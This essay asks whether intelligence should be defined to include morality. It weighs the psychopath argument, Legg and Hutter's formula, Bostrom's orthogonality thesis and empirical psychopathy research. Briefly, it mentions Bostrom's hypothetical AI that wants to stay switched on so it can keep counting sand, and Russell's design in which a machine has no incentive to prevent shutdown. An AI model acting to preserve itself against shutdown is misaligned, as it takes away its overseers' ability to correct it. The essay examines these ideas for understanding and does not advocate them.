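# Should Intelligence Be Defined to Include Morality? Rational Goal Pursuit and Trustworthy AI

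## The psychopath argument and the terms it uses

Researchers in artificial intelligence commonly define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many kinds of situation. This definition allows any goal, so a person or machine that pursues a cruel aim with great skill counts as intelligent. Some critics think an agent indifferent to right and wrong lacks part of what intelligence is. Others keep the definition and look for another word for systems that are both able and good. The dispute is partly about words, but anyone who takes intelligence to include morality may also expect a more intelligent machine to be safer. The usual test case is psychopathy, a personality condition marked by lack of empathy and remorse, manipulation and, in most clinical measures, impulsive antisocial conduct. Some people with the condition seem to be able but lack conscience.

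Bernard Madoff, the New York financier whom the FBI arrested in 2008, ran a Ponzi scheme, in which he paid investors their supposed returns with other investors' money. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A decade after Bernie Madoff’s arrest, FBI agents reveal more* (2018) gives the sum as $64.8 billion and, citing the agents, the length of the fraud as roughly 45 years. IFLScience's *Bernie Madoff was probably a psychopath* gives a more cautious "at least 17 years", during which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, investigated him more than once and did not stop him. Meanwhile, according to Fortune's *How Bernie did it*, Nasdaq made him its chairman, Congress invited him to testify, and the SEC appointed him to industry panels.

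24/7 Wall St.'s *Madoff* (2009) credits Bernard Madoff with "a colossal intelligence", and most English speakers would probably find nothing odd in the phrase. Fortune's *How they failed to catch Madoff* (2011) is less flattering. It reports that he kept changing his story, that written records contradicted much of it, and that the SEC could have caught him with one phone call. If that is right, some of his success was due to other people's negligence, and a long run of luck in one friendly setting is weak evidence of an ability to achieve goals in many settings.

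It is also unclear that he had no conscience. The psychopathy researcher Clive Boddy, whom IFLScience quotes, says that Madoff scored highly on two measures of psychopathy. Salon (2011), on the other hand, noted that he had voiced a great deal of remorse. Then again, in a 2017 deposition reported by Daily Maverick, he partly blamed his earliest and richest investors and said that his biggest mistake was not going to trial. Nothing below turns on the diagnosis. A reader who doubts it can substitute Harry Lime, the racketeer of the film *The Third Man*, whom the psychologist Robert Hare considers a psychopath, according to Jewish Standard's *Inside the mind of Bernard Madoff*. (A fictional character shows only that such a person is imaginable, which is less than a real one would show.)

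The argument that people build on such cases has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, whatever the goals are.
2. A psychopath can pursue goals rationally.
3. A psychopath lacks moral motivation.
4. So there can be immoral intelligence.

The definition in step 1 is old in AI. *Stream-of-consciousness thoughts on language and AI* quotes Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field, who wrote in 1976 that they measure a system's intelligence by how well it achieves stated ends when its environment makes that difficult.

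Monique Wonderly's philosophical survey *Psychopathy, Agency, and Practical Reason* supports step 2 by describing psychopaths as perfectly capable of basic means-end reasoning, though it also reports that some philosophers think they plan too badly to count as rational. Nerantzi (2025), in *“All AIs are Psychopaths”?*, avoids most of this problem by using the "subclinical" psychopath, who lacks empathy and remorse but is not impulsive, thinks strategically and often does well in a white-collar job. Step 3 is also disputed, although it sounds true by definition. In The Common Reader's *Time to Turn Psychopathy Over to AI?*, the critic Larsen claims that people diagnosed with psychopathy perform no differently from anyone else in empathy experiments.

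The conclusion does not quite follow even if all three premises are granted. The same person has to both plan rationally and lack moral motivation. If the only psychopaths who planned well were those with some conscience left, both premises could be true of the group without giving an example of immoral intelligence. The argument also moves from "lacks moral motivation" to "immoral". An agent without moral motivation is amoral, and Nerantzi writes of "amoral calculators". A man who cares for nobody and wants only to complete his stamp collection might never wrong anyone. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that the agent's goals or the means it picks wrong other people. The swindler easily meets that condition. Since the conclusion is only that immoral intelligence *can* exist, one sound case is enough, even if most psychopaths are poor planners.

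### Goals, means and motives

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to something else. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) imagines an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Staying switched on would be an instrumental goal for that machine, because it cannot count while it is off.

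Instrumental rationality is skill in choosing effective means to the goals one already has. Bostrom illustrates it with an example from Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any pain that will fall on a future Tuesday, so he would rather suffer agony on a Tuesday than a twinge on a Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but observes that the man could still plan impeccably, for instance by booking all his dental surgery for Tuesdays. In step 2 of the argument, "rationally" must be read in this narrow sense. A critic who replies that a fully rational person would care about others may be right, but is using "rational" in a different sense.

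*Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, by the psychologists Simon Myers and Everett, also divides "morality" into two parts, moral competence and moral motivation, and measures both with a questionnaire. Moral competence is the ability to recognise, predict and explain what is morally right or wrong. The questions about it cover how much an agent knows about moral norms, how well it can predict when its actions will have morally good or bad outcomes, and how well it can justify them. Moral motivation is being moved to act by moral considerations, and the questions about it cover concern to avoid harm, motivation to help and concern for fairness. Someone who knows that a hard kick will hurt a dog, and that most people condemn kicking dogs, has some moral competence, and if they hold back because the dog would suffer, they have moral motivation too.

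Madoff's guilty plea suggests that he knew his conduct was wrong but wasn't motivated enough by that knowledge to stop. BU Today's *How Mad Is Bernard Madoff?* quotes him as telling the court, "I knew what I was doing was wrong, indeed criminal". This is limited evidence, since a defendant who is pleading guilty has reasons to say such things.

The term "moral competence" can mislead because Nerantzi uses it more broadly than this report does. She means the capacity both to form genuine moral judgments and to be motivated by them, so a psychopath lacks it almost by definition. In the narrower sense used here, a psychopath may have plenty of it. Her usage is close to the philosophical position that anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong feels at least some pull against doing it. Someone who understood what morality demands and did not care would refute that position. Wonderly notes that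 philosophers call such a person the "rational amoralist". Philosophers dispute whether such a person is possible, and the psychopath is the usual candidate.

### Two uses of the same conclusion

Even if the argument works, defenders of an inclusive definition, on which nothing is fully intelligent unless it is also moral, take its conclusion as a refutation of the definition in step 1. They consider "immoral intelligence" a contradiction, or close to one, and the facts about psychopaths are hard to deny, so they reject the definition instead. They can call Madoff cunning or effective and still deny that he was fully intelligent.

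Other people accept the same conclusion. They say that intelligence can obviously be immoral, since there have been brilliant swindlers and poisoners. They conclude that "intelligent" does not cover everything one would want a powerful machine to be, and that a second word is needed.

So the two camps can agree on every fact about psychopaths and on the logic. They disagree about how bad the phrase "immoral intelligence" sounds, and the four steps cannot settle that. Ordinary usage doesn't help much either. People speak of Madoff's colossal intelligence, but in one experiment by Myers and Everett, British participants who read that an agent was very low in morality rated it as less intelligent than did those who read that it was extremely moral. Participants also rated an immoral man called Tom as less intelligent than an equally immoral AI.

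The word "intelligence" easily causes confusion, as it did in a public debate between the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell about whether AI poses an existential risk. According to the summary in *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, Mitchell argued that a machine that burned up all the energy in the universe to carry out a simple errand would lack common sense that even humans have, and so could not be superhumanly intelligent. Russell answered that a powerful system could pursue harmful goals as well as beneficial ones. According to the post, Russell used the word to mean flexible influence over the future, while Mitchell used it to mean something like friendliness or helpfulness.

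That diagnosis seems right about Russell but a little hasty about Mitchell. Her example, as reported, concerns a machine that fails to understand what people mean, which is a failure of competence. Mitchell's kind of common sense would give a machine an accurate picture of human wishes, but showing that the machine must then care about them would take a further argument. A commenter under the post gives the example of a grown child who may understand perfectly well what his parents wanted him to want and still keep his own desires. An inclusive definition that requires only understanding therefore does not yet exclude the psychopath.

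Under the separate-names proposal, "intelligence" means the ability to achieve goals, and a system counts as "trustworthy AI" when it is morally integrated, meaning that moral considerations govern both the goals it adopts and the means it uses. A system that tested drugs on unwilling patients to cure a disease would not qualify, because its means would be vile even though its goal was good. Nor would a system that sold cigarettes to teenagers, even through scrupulously honest advertising, because its goal would be bad.

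This version of the proposal is a reconstruction and should not be attributed to any particular author, but parts of it resemble published ideas. In *General purpose intelligence*, the mathematician Stuart Armstrong complains that "intelligence" has too many connotations and says that "efficiency" would be a better term for what he means, though he keeps "intelligence" because it is well established. He too wants separate names, but he would rename the ability, whereas the proposal keeps the ability's name and renames the combination. Official guidelines already use the proposal's second label, "trustworthy AI", for a wider set of legal, ethical and technical requirements.

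### Meaning, production and correlation

Someone who says that intelligence and morality go together may be making any of three claims:

- Meaning: being moral is part of what "intelligent" means.
- Production: becoming more intelligent makes an agent more moral.
- Correlation: intelligent agents tend to be more moral than unintelligent ones, for whatever reason.

People slip between these claims without noticing, but different evidence counts against each. No psychopath, however gifted, can refute the meaning claim, because anyone who holds it will decline to call him fully intelligent. A single gifted psychopath would refute the production claim in its strict form, which says that enough intelligence always produces morality. He would not refute the correlation claim, just as one short basketball player does not show that height and basketball are unrelated.

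Armstrong names several defenders of the production claim, including András Kornai, who builds on the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent must, to be consistent, respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being. Armstrong opens with a list of eminent scientists that ranges from the humanitarian (Darwin) through the vindictive (Newton) to the evil, such as Shirō Ishii, who ran lethal experiments on prisoners for the Japanese army. The list is a fair answer to the view that high intelligence guarantees decency, but it is very weak evidence about the correlation between the two because Armstrong picked the names.

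Capability can correlate with good behaviour without producing it. Myers and Everett cite growing evidence that the more capable of today's deployed AI models also agree better with human moral intuitions, and they attribute this largely to deliberate safety training. On that account, the two rise together because developers work on both, and a capable model without that training would not show the same alignment.

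Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. It contradicts the strict production claim but, as Myers and Everett point out, is compatible with a correlation, because it concerns which agents are possible, not which are common. The psychopath argument is much more modest, because it requires only one combination of high ability and bad goals, while the thesis allows nearly every combination of ability and goals.

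The orthogonality thesis assumes that intelligence means the ability to achieve goals. Bostrom says explicitly that he means instrumental rationality. He adds that the thesis could hold even if there were moral facts that motivate every fully rational agent, because an agent might plan flawlessly and still lack whatever else full rationality requires. Defining intelligence to include morality would make the thesis false without changing any machine. Rejecting the thesis on those grounds therefore does not answer Bostrom's worry about powerful systems with bad goals, which can be stated without the word "intelligence".

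People who are not philosophers may not keep the claims apart. In another of Myers and Everett's experiments, 353 British participants read about a man or an AI of high or low intelligence, and were told to understand intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent is working towards. That rules out the meaning claim by stipulation. Participants still rated the more intelligent agent higher on moral competence, which is reasonable enough, and also on moral motivation. The effect on motivation was smaller but clear, with a partial eta squared of 0.16 against 0.50 for competence (the share of otherwise unexplained variation that the difference in intelligence accounts for). A further 365 participants read about a man or an AI whose intelligence rose from very low to superhuman, and said how far the agent's other traits would change as a result. They expected both the man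 and the AI to become more knowledgeable about morality and more strongly moved by it.

That is the production claim, or a loose version of it. The experiments tested what people in Britain believe, so they are not evidence about machines. They do suggest a difficulty for the separate-names proposal, since many participants still expected morality to come with intelligence after the questionnaire gave them the goal-achievement definition in plain words.

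## Intelligence as the ability to achieve goals

The psychopath argument starts from the claim that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, whatever the goals are. Researchers have stated this idea in several forms, which differ in whose goals count. That difference determines whether an agent's scruples make it count as less intelligent.

In *Universal Intelligence*, the AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007) looked for what expert definitions of human intelligence had in common and concluded that "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." In their version, the goals come from outside the agent. The environment sends the agent a number, called the reward, that indicates how good its current situation is, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. Similarly, a dog in training always wants treats, and the trainer decides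 whether it gets them for sitting or for fetching.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean instrumental rationality, including skill at prediction and planning, in pursuit of the agent's own goals. He chose this notion because he wants to work out what different kinds of system would do. He also says an agent could be superintelligent without being fully instrumentally rational in every domain.

Armstrong, who would have preferred the word "efficiency" to "intelligence", asks whether an agent can effectively achieve *its* goals in general situations, and ignores how it works inside. This requires a way to tell what its goals are, and he suggests an informal one: an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If it ends up making ice cream in any circumstances, ice cream is presumably among its goals. "Efficiency" has the advantage that people don't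 expect an efficient person to be kind. But the word also suggests using few resources, which Legg and Hutter deliberately leave out of their definition of intelligence. They point out that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

Like Armstrong, Stuart Russell (2022) defines intelligence in terms of achieving goals. In *If We Succeed*, he calls a machine intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve its objectives. He traces the idea to Aristotle's remark that we deliberate about means, not ends. He thinks this definition is perfectly reasonable for humans, but that AI researchers made a mistake in trying to build machines that fit it, because people can hardly ever state their objectives completely and correctly.

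Writing in the New York Times, Russell (2019) called machines "beneficial" to the extent that we can expect their actions to achieve *our* objectives. He describes intelligence as "unary", because it applies to a machine by itself, and benefit as "binary", because it relates a machine to people. A chess program that always plays to win is equally strong against a grandmaster who wants a hard game and a child who wants encouragement, but it benefits only the grandmaster. Russell would build beneficial machines by leaving them uncertain about what people want, so that they have to learn it from what people do. Under certain assumptions, a machine with this uncertainty never has an incentive to stop people from switching it off.

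This is structured much like the separate-names proposal, since Russell keeps "intelligent" for goal achievement and adds "beneficial" for what else we want. But "beneficial" does not mean "moral". A machine that served a swindler would be beneficial to the swindler, and Russell lists the preferences of evil individuals among the problems that still need work.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

Only Legg and Hutter turned their definition into mathematics. The intelligence of an agent, written Υ(π), is

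Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all environments μ. The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent. Formally it is a rule that takes everything the agent has observed, received and done so far, and gives the next action or a probability for each possible action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives the next observation and reward. Legg and Hutter include every environment that a computer could in principle simulate, provided that its total reward never exceeds 1.
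- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Mathematicians call this its Kolmogorov complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Every extra bit of description halves it.

One of their examples of an environment is a game in which the player guesses how many of two coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, an agent that always guesses "one" wins half the rounds, and no agent can expect to do better. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess.

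The weights are needed because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. The expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a polynomial that fits those four numbers just as well continues with 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the formula.

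The formula gives sensible results in easy cases. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, gets a very low score because it can only play chess, which is one environment with a small weight. A crude program that remembers which actions have worked would score higher. However, nobody can calculate exact scores, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) admit in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes it hard to build a practical test from the definition.

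Legg and Hutter say that consciousness, emotion and the soul matter to their measure only so far as they measurably affect performance. This is their standard reply to people who complain that the formula leaves these things out. They do not discuss conscience, but the same reply would cover it, and a conscience can certainly affect performance.

### What scruples cost

Suppose there are two tasks. One is harmless, say sorting letters, and has a description one bit long, so its weight is 0.5. The other is selling used cars in a town where lying pays best, and has a description two bits long, so its weight is 0.25. (No real task has such a short description, but small numbers keep the sum readable.) An unscrupulous agent earns 0.9 on both tasks. A scrupulous agent earns 0.9 at sorting letters, but it refuses to lie about the cars and earns only 0.3 from selling them. If the two agents do equally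 well in every other environment, we can leave those out. Then:

- Unscrupulous agent: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.675
- Scrupulous agent: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.525

So Legg and Hutter's measure does more than allow for immoral intelligence. Of two agents that differ only in their scruples, it ranks the one without them higher. Nor does this depend on the weights I have chosen for the example

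If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, an unscrupulous agent that does at least as well as a scrupulous one on every task, and better on one, is the more intelligent of the two. An unscrupulous agent can be honest whenever honesty helps it achieve its goals, but it can also lie when lying helps, which a scrupulous agent cannot do. The best possible agent that never lies therefore cannot outscore the best possible agent overall.

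The penalty may be tiny, though. An environment containing people who could be deceived would need a long program, and even a thousand-bit program would give it a weight of only about 1 in 10^301. The argument also concerns ideal agents. A liar who keeps getting caught may do worse than an honest seller. Where honesty works better, the honest seller also saves the time that the liar spends trying out lies.

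The formula also leaves out one way in which scruples help an agent achieve its goals. Bostrom mentions that an agent might adopt the final goal of honouring its commitments, and let others verify that it has this goal, because partners would then be willing to make deals with it. In Legg and Hutter's set-up, the environment receives only the agent's actions, so anyone in it who wants to offer better terms to an honest agent has to judge honesty from past conduct. People can't inspect each other's characters very well either, but they try, and a good reputation among friends is worth money.

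Any commitment that competes with the reward lowers an agent's score, whether the commitment is good or bad, so the measure does not favour vice. A sadist who hurts customers when kindness would sell more cars loses reward, and so does a fanatic who stops work to preach. The ideal agent on this measure has no aim other than reward.

### Scoring an agent by its own goals

The penalty disappears if we score agents by their own goals, as Bostrom, Armstrong and Russell do. The scrupulous seller wants to sell cars without lying, not to sell as many as possible by any means. This is an ordinary kind of goal, and *Defining and Exploring the Intelligence Space* (Rosenbloom, 2023) explicitly counts abiding by norms or constraints as a goal.

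One simple way to compare agents with different goals is to divide what each agent achieves by the most that any agent with the same goals could achieve. Suppose the best honest seller in town could earn only a third of the full reward. The scrupulous agent's 0.3 is then 0.9 of the most its goals allow. The unscrupulous agent achieves 0.9 out of a possible 1, so its ratio is also 0.9. Both agents now score 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.675, so scruples do not lower the score.

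Legg and Hutter come close to allowing this. They say that a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system, which interprets the state of the world and rewards the agent accordingly, but they treat it as part of the environment for convenience. If the goal system gave no reward for sales made by lying, the scrupulous agent would lose nothing by refusing to lie. They would not give the agent complete control of its own rewards, because the perfect agent could then give itself the maximum reward all the time, which they compare to taking drugs.

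Scoring agents by their own goals favors those with easy goals. A hermit who wants only to sit in the shade gets almost everything he wants, while a biologist who wants to cure cancer may get almost nothing. Few people would conclude that the hermit is more intelligent. Armstrong's phrase "in general situations" helps a little, since the hermit would also have to find shade in a desert or talk his way out of prison, but finding shade is still easier than curing cancer. Legg and Hutter avoid the problem by setting every agent the same tasks, but this lowers the scores of agents whose scruples limit what they will do. A definition that scores agents by their own goals therefore has to account for how hard those goals are.

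### Novel goals and fast learning

Another way to remove the penalty is to ask what an agent *could* do. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, define human intelligence as a person's maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal by perceptual and cognitive processes, and artificial intelligence as an artificial system's maximal capacity to do so by computational algorithms. They require novelty because someone who succeeds at a familiar task may only be showing achievement or expertise. In 2024 they judged that AI systems had given more evidence of achievement and expertise than of intelligence.

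They say "maximal capacity" because people do not always use the ability they have. The correlation between overall intelligence and how much people typically engage in intellectual activity is only about 0.45. They criticize Legg and Hutter's older definition partly for not making this distinction explicit. In the car seller example, a seller who could lie brilliantly but refuses to has the same capacity as one who does lie, so the refusal should not lower the score. Legg and Hutter's formula depends only on what the agent does, so it cannot distinguish a refusal from an inability. In practice an examiner may not be able to either, because a refusal does not show her how good the lie would have been.

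Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, moves further away from goal achievement. He defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency in acquiring skills "over a scope of tasks, with respect to priors, experience, and generalization difficulty". Priors are what the system starts with, experience is the practice it has had, and generalization difficulty is roughly how far the tasks differ from that practice. Chollet treats skill as only the output of intelligence, so if two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at chess, one after a hundred games and the other after a million, the one that needed fewer games is more intelligent. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) compares this to schools, where people tend to call students gifted for learning quickly rather than for knowing many facts.

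Chollet does not claim that his definition is the one true definition of intelligence, and others doubt that it is. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) grants that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the broad everyday notion reduces to it. Gignac and Szodorai object that learning is only one of many parts of human intelligence. ARC-AGI, the set of puzzles that puts Chollet's definition into practice, is easy for humans and resists memorization, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) cautions that it may measure aptitude for that class of puzzle more than general intelligence.

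Neither proposal appears to help someone who objects to the phrase "immoral intelligence." Gignac and Szodorai's definition still mentions goals and requires only that they be novel, and a new kind of fraud is a novel goal. Chollet's definition does not mention goals, but a skill needs some standard of success, so every task implies a goal. As *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out, the definition also applies whether or not a system sets its own goals. A forger who can copy any signature after seeing it twice is a very efficient learner. The case for immoral intelligence therefore does not depend on the goal-achievement definition in particular.

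### Power and resources

A common objection to defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals is that it confuses intelligence with power. The definition seems to imply that the world's most powerful dictator is also its most intelligent person, and that Stalin was more intelligent than any physicist of his time, which hardly anyone believes.

Intelligence, defined as the ability to achieve goals, does sound like power, which Russell defines as the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of the objectives and actions of others. People usually distinguish the two by separating a person's ability from his resources. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, did this when he defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", a definition that Legg and Hutter quote. By this definition, Stalin's secret police doesn't count toward his intelligence,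 because it wasn't part of his computation. Legg and Hutter's formula makes the same distinction by putting every agent into the same environments. An army is part of the environment, so a comparison between Stalin and a physicist must give the army to both or to neither.

The formula also discounts luck. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a man lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?". A player who says yes gets the note. After twelve rounds any sensible player says yes, but in the thirteenth round the man shoots a player who says yes. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still call yes the more intelligent answer, because intelligence means choosing what is likely to succeed given what one knows.

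A dictator's career is still some evidence of his intelligence. A man who starts with little and outmanoeuvres determined rivals for years is probably good at predicting what people will do. But his career is only one attempt in one environment, and many people who never became dictators never tried to.

The reply works well for people because a person is usually easy to distinguish from his resources. That distinction is harder to draw for machines. Legg and Hutter place no limit on an agent's computing power, and they would count even an enormous look-up table of ready-made answers as intelligent if it performed well enough. Extra processors can therefore make a machine more intelligent, even though extra advisers do not make a dictator more intelligent. One could treat the dictator and his advisers as a single agent, as Russell does with corporations and nations, but the intelligence measured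 would then be the regime's rather than the dictator's.

The same reply applies to Madoff, whose standing at Nasdaq and inattentive regulator were resources too.

### Whether there is one scale

In *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, Arnold (2026) interviews the philosopher Tim Crane, who doubts that intelligence has a nature that science could discover. Crane considers it an evaluative concept, like morality or rationality. People think, and we judge some of their thinking intelligent. The judgment depends on context, since someone may be poor at mathematics but very good at understanding what motivates other people. He thinks IQ tests measure only a narrow, stipulated notion of intelligence. He concludes that no single scale could rank people, animals and machines, and that there is no such thing as Bostrom's superintelligence.

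Even if "intelligent" is an evaluative term, it doesn't seem to follow that intelligence has no scale. Diving judges evaluate dives and still rank them. They can do this because they have agreed on scoring rules, and Crane may reasonably reply that nobody has agreed on such rules for intelligence. Legg and Hutter offer some, but their rules are not fully determinate. The weights depend on the length of the shortest description, which can change with the programming language (strictly, with what they call the reference machine).

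The scrupulous agent scores 0.9 at sorting letters and 0.3 at selling cars, while a specialist swindler scores 0.3 and 0.9. With the original weights, the scrupulous agent wins by 0.525 to 0.375. In a language that swaps the two weights, the swindler wins by the same margin. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the order of agents can change in this way. They expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines, but say that no elegant solution exists yet.

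Russell accepts the goal-achievement definition but rejects a single scale of intelligence, which he calls "completely inapplicable" to AI. He notes that a search engine remembers very well but cannot plan, while a chess program plans very well but cannot remember. Rosenbloom replaces the single definition with a space of possible kinds of intelligence, built around three nested levels. The lowest level is choosing actions that achieve one's goals here and now, the next adds lifelong learning, and the highest adds much of the rest of human mental life, including language, feelings and collaboration.

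If Crane is right, claims about machines that are more intelligent than us "overall" are hard to defend, although many could be restated as claims about particular abilities. His view is much less of a problem for the psychopath argument, which needs only a single case and doesn't require ranking people against bacteria. Crane's comparison with morality also doesn't show that intelligence is partly moral. We evaluate alibis and kitchen knives too, but not morally, and a murderer can have a good alibi. His view leaves open whether, when we call someone intelligent, we judge only how well they choose their means or also what they choose to pursue.

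## Whether psychopaths pursue their goals rationally

The psychopath argument needs a person who plans well and lacks moral motivation, but clinical descriptions of psychopathy have given it mixed support from the start. Hervey Cleckley, the American psychiatrist whose book *The Mask of Sanity* (1941) did most to define the condition, thought the psychopath was "usually more clever than the average person", a remark quoted in *Psychopathy, intelligence and emotional responding in a non-forensic sample*. Yet he also listed failure to follow any life plan among the typical signs. Vitale, MacCoon and Newman (2011), in *Emotion facilitation and passive avoidance learning in psychopathic female offenders*, quote his complaint that the psychopath shows "the most execrable judgment" about reaching what one would take to be his ends. If Cleckley was right on both counts, his patients were clever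 people who were bad at getting what they wanted, which is awkward for anyone who defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals.

### What the checklist measures

Most researchers measure psychopathy with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which Robert Hare and his collaborators developed. According to *Instrumental rationality in psychopathy* (Jurjako and Malatesti, 2016), a trained clinician interviews the person, studies the case files and scores each of 20 items 0, 1 or 2, for a maximum of 40. North American researchers usually count anyone who scores 30 or more as a psychopath, while European researchers often use a cutoff of 25.

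Eight items cover interpersonal and emotional traits: superficial charm, grandiosity, lying, manipulation, lack of remorse, shallow emotion, callousness and refusal to accept responsibility. Most of the others cover an impulsive and antisocial way of life, including proneness to boredom, living off other people, poor self-control, irresponsibility, juvenile delinquency and a lack of realistic long-term goals.

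The psychopath argument depends on there being someone who has the interpersonal and emotional traits but is not impulsive. A man who scored full points on those eight traits and zero on everything else would have 16, far below either threshold. A man with those eight traits who also keeps his temper, meets his obligations, thinks before he acts and has realistic long-term goals could reach 30 only by scoring 14 of the remaining 16 points, for items such as several short marriages, juvenile delinquency and a return to prison after breaking the terms of his release. The checklist counts poor planning as a symptom, so the people it identifies can be expected to plan poorly.

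Someone with a high score doesn't necessarily lack a conscience either. A person who felt remorse, empathized with others and had deep emotions would lose only six points, and could in principle score 34. Such people are presumably rare, because the traits tend to occur together. But the argument needs people who pursue their goals rationally and lack a conscience, and a diagnosis alone doesn't establish either.

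Hare designed the checklist for use with prisoners, and researchers have used it mostly in prisons. Their samples therefore leave out psychopaths who avoid getting caught, which may make psychopaths seem worse at pursuing their goals than they are. The checklist is also harder to apply to women, because several items require a long criminal record and women commit fewer crimes. Vitale and colleagues therefore lowered the threshold to 24 for the women they tested.

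The word "psychopath" can also mislead by suggesting a distinct type of person. *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems* (Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues, 2019) notes that statistical work strongly favors treating psychopathy as a matter of degree. In most of the studies below, a psychopath is someone who scored above a cutoff the researchers chose.

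### Intelligence tests

Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues pooled 94 studies of psychopathy and related conditions, with 46,784 participants. They found a tiny correlation of −0.07 between psychopathy and general intelligence, where 0 means no linear relation and −1 a perfect inverse one. If both traits follow a bell curve, a person whose psychopathy score is two standard deviations above average (higher than about 98 percent of people) has an expected IQ of about 98, where the average is 100. About 1.6 percent of people with that score would have an IQ above 130, compared with 2.3 percent of everyone. Hannibal Lecter, the cultured murderer in *The Silence of the Lambs*, is therefore a poor guide to the typical psychopath, though a very clever psychopath would not be extraordinarily rare.

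The small deficit was associated with the impulsive and antisocial traits, whose correlation with intelligence was −0.09. The interpersonal and emotional traits together had a correlation of 0.01, which is indistinguishable from zero. Within that group, however, charm, grandiosity and manipulation correlated with slightly higher intelligence (0.14), and coldness and lack of remorse with slightly lower intelligence (−0.16). Coldness is the closest thing on the checklist to a lack of moral motivation, so its negative correlation is mild evidence against the idea of the brilliant man without a conscience, though much too weak to rule out such people. The results also varied between studies by far more than chance would explain, so an average may not describe any particular population well.

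Michels (2021), in *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, found almost the same overall figure, −0.075, from 34,253 people. The two reviews are not fully independent, because Michels searched the earlier review's references and many of the underlying studies are probably the same. In Michels's analysis, charm and manipulation were unrelated to intelligence, so the 0.14 may not be real.

Michels also obtained raw data from seven studies, covering 966 people. Surprisingly, the correlation in the combined data was −0.32, although most of the seven data sets showed only about −0.1 on their own. Each sample may have been too uniform to reveal the true relation, or pooling people from very different places may have produced a correlation that hardly exists within any one place. Michels puts more trust in the larger analysis, which seems right.

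Even the small deficit may disappear outside prisons. In *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection*, O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues found no consistent relation between psychopathy and mental ability in 48 samples, which, as Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues point out, excluded prisoners and psychiatric patients. Researchers tend to use Hare's checklist in prisons and questionnaires elsewhere, so Michels could not tell whether differences between prison and other samples come from the people or from the test.

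None of this does much to settle whether psychopaths pursue their goals rationally. People take intelligence tests in a quiet room and work on clearly stated problems, so their scores don't show whether they would stop gambling while they were ahead.

### Learning from punishment

Psychologists have tested something closer to that with passive-avoidance tasks, in which people must learn to withhold a response that brings punishment. Jurjako and Malatesti describe an early one that David Lykken ran in 1957. Participants worked through a "mental maze" of 20 decision points, each with four levers. One lever moved them forward, and one of the three wrong levers also gave an electric shock. People should learn to avoid the shocks with practice, but psychopaths kept pressing the shock levers more often than the comparison group did.

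Newman and Kosson (1986), in *Passive Avoidance Learning in Psychopathic and Nonpsychopathic Offenders*, gave 60 white male prisoners a computer task in which they had to learn when to respond and when to hold back. When the prisoners could both win and lose money, the psychopaths failed to hold back more often than the others did. When the prisoners could only lose money, the psychopaths did as well as the others. So psychopaths can learn from punishment, but they seem to learn badly from it while they are chasing a reward.

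The following year, Newman and colleagues devised a card game that illustrates this weakness. Each player starts with ten chips and may quit at any time. The experimenters stack the pack so that the chance of losing rises by ten percentage points with every ten cards, until losing is certain. A sensible player stops around the middle, but psychopaths tend to play on and lose what they have won. Psychopaths played as well as other people when the experimenters made them pause before each choice and showed them their net winnings.

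Several research teams have replicated the passive-avoidance result in male prisoners. Vitale and colleagues looked for it among white women in a Wisconsin prison. The women saw two-digit numbers on a screen and won or lost ten cents each time they pressed a button. The researchers expected the clearest effect among women low in anxiety. Among these women, psychopaths averaged 17.25 wrong presses and the others 15.65. With 22 women in one group and 40 in the other, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

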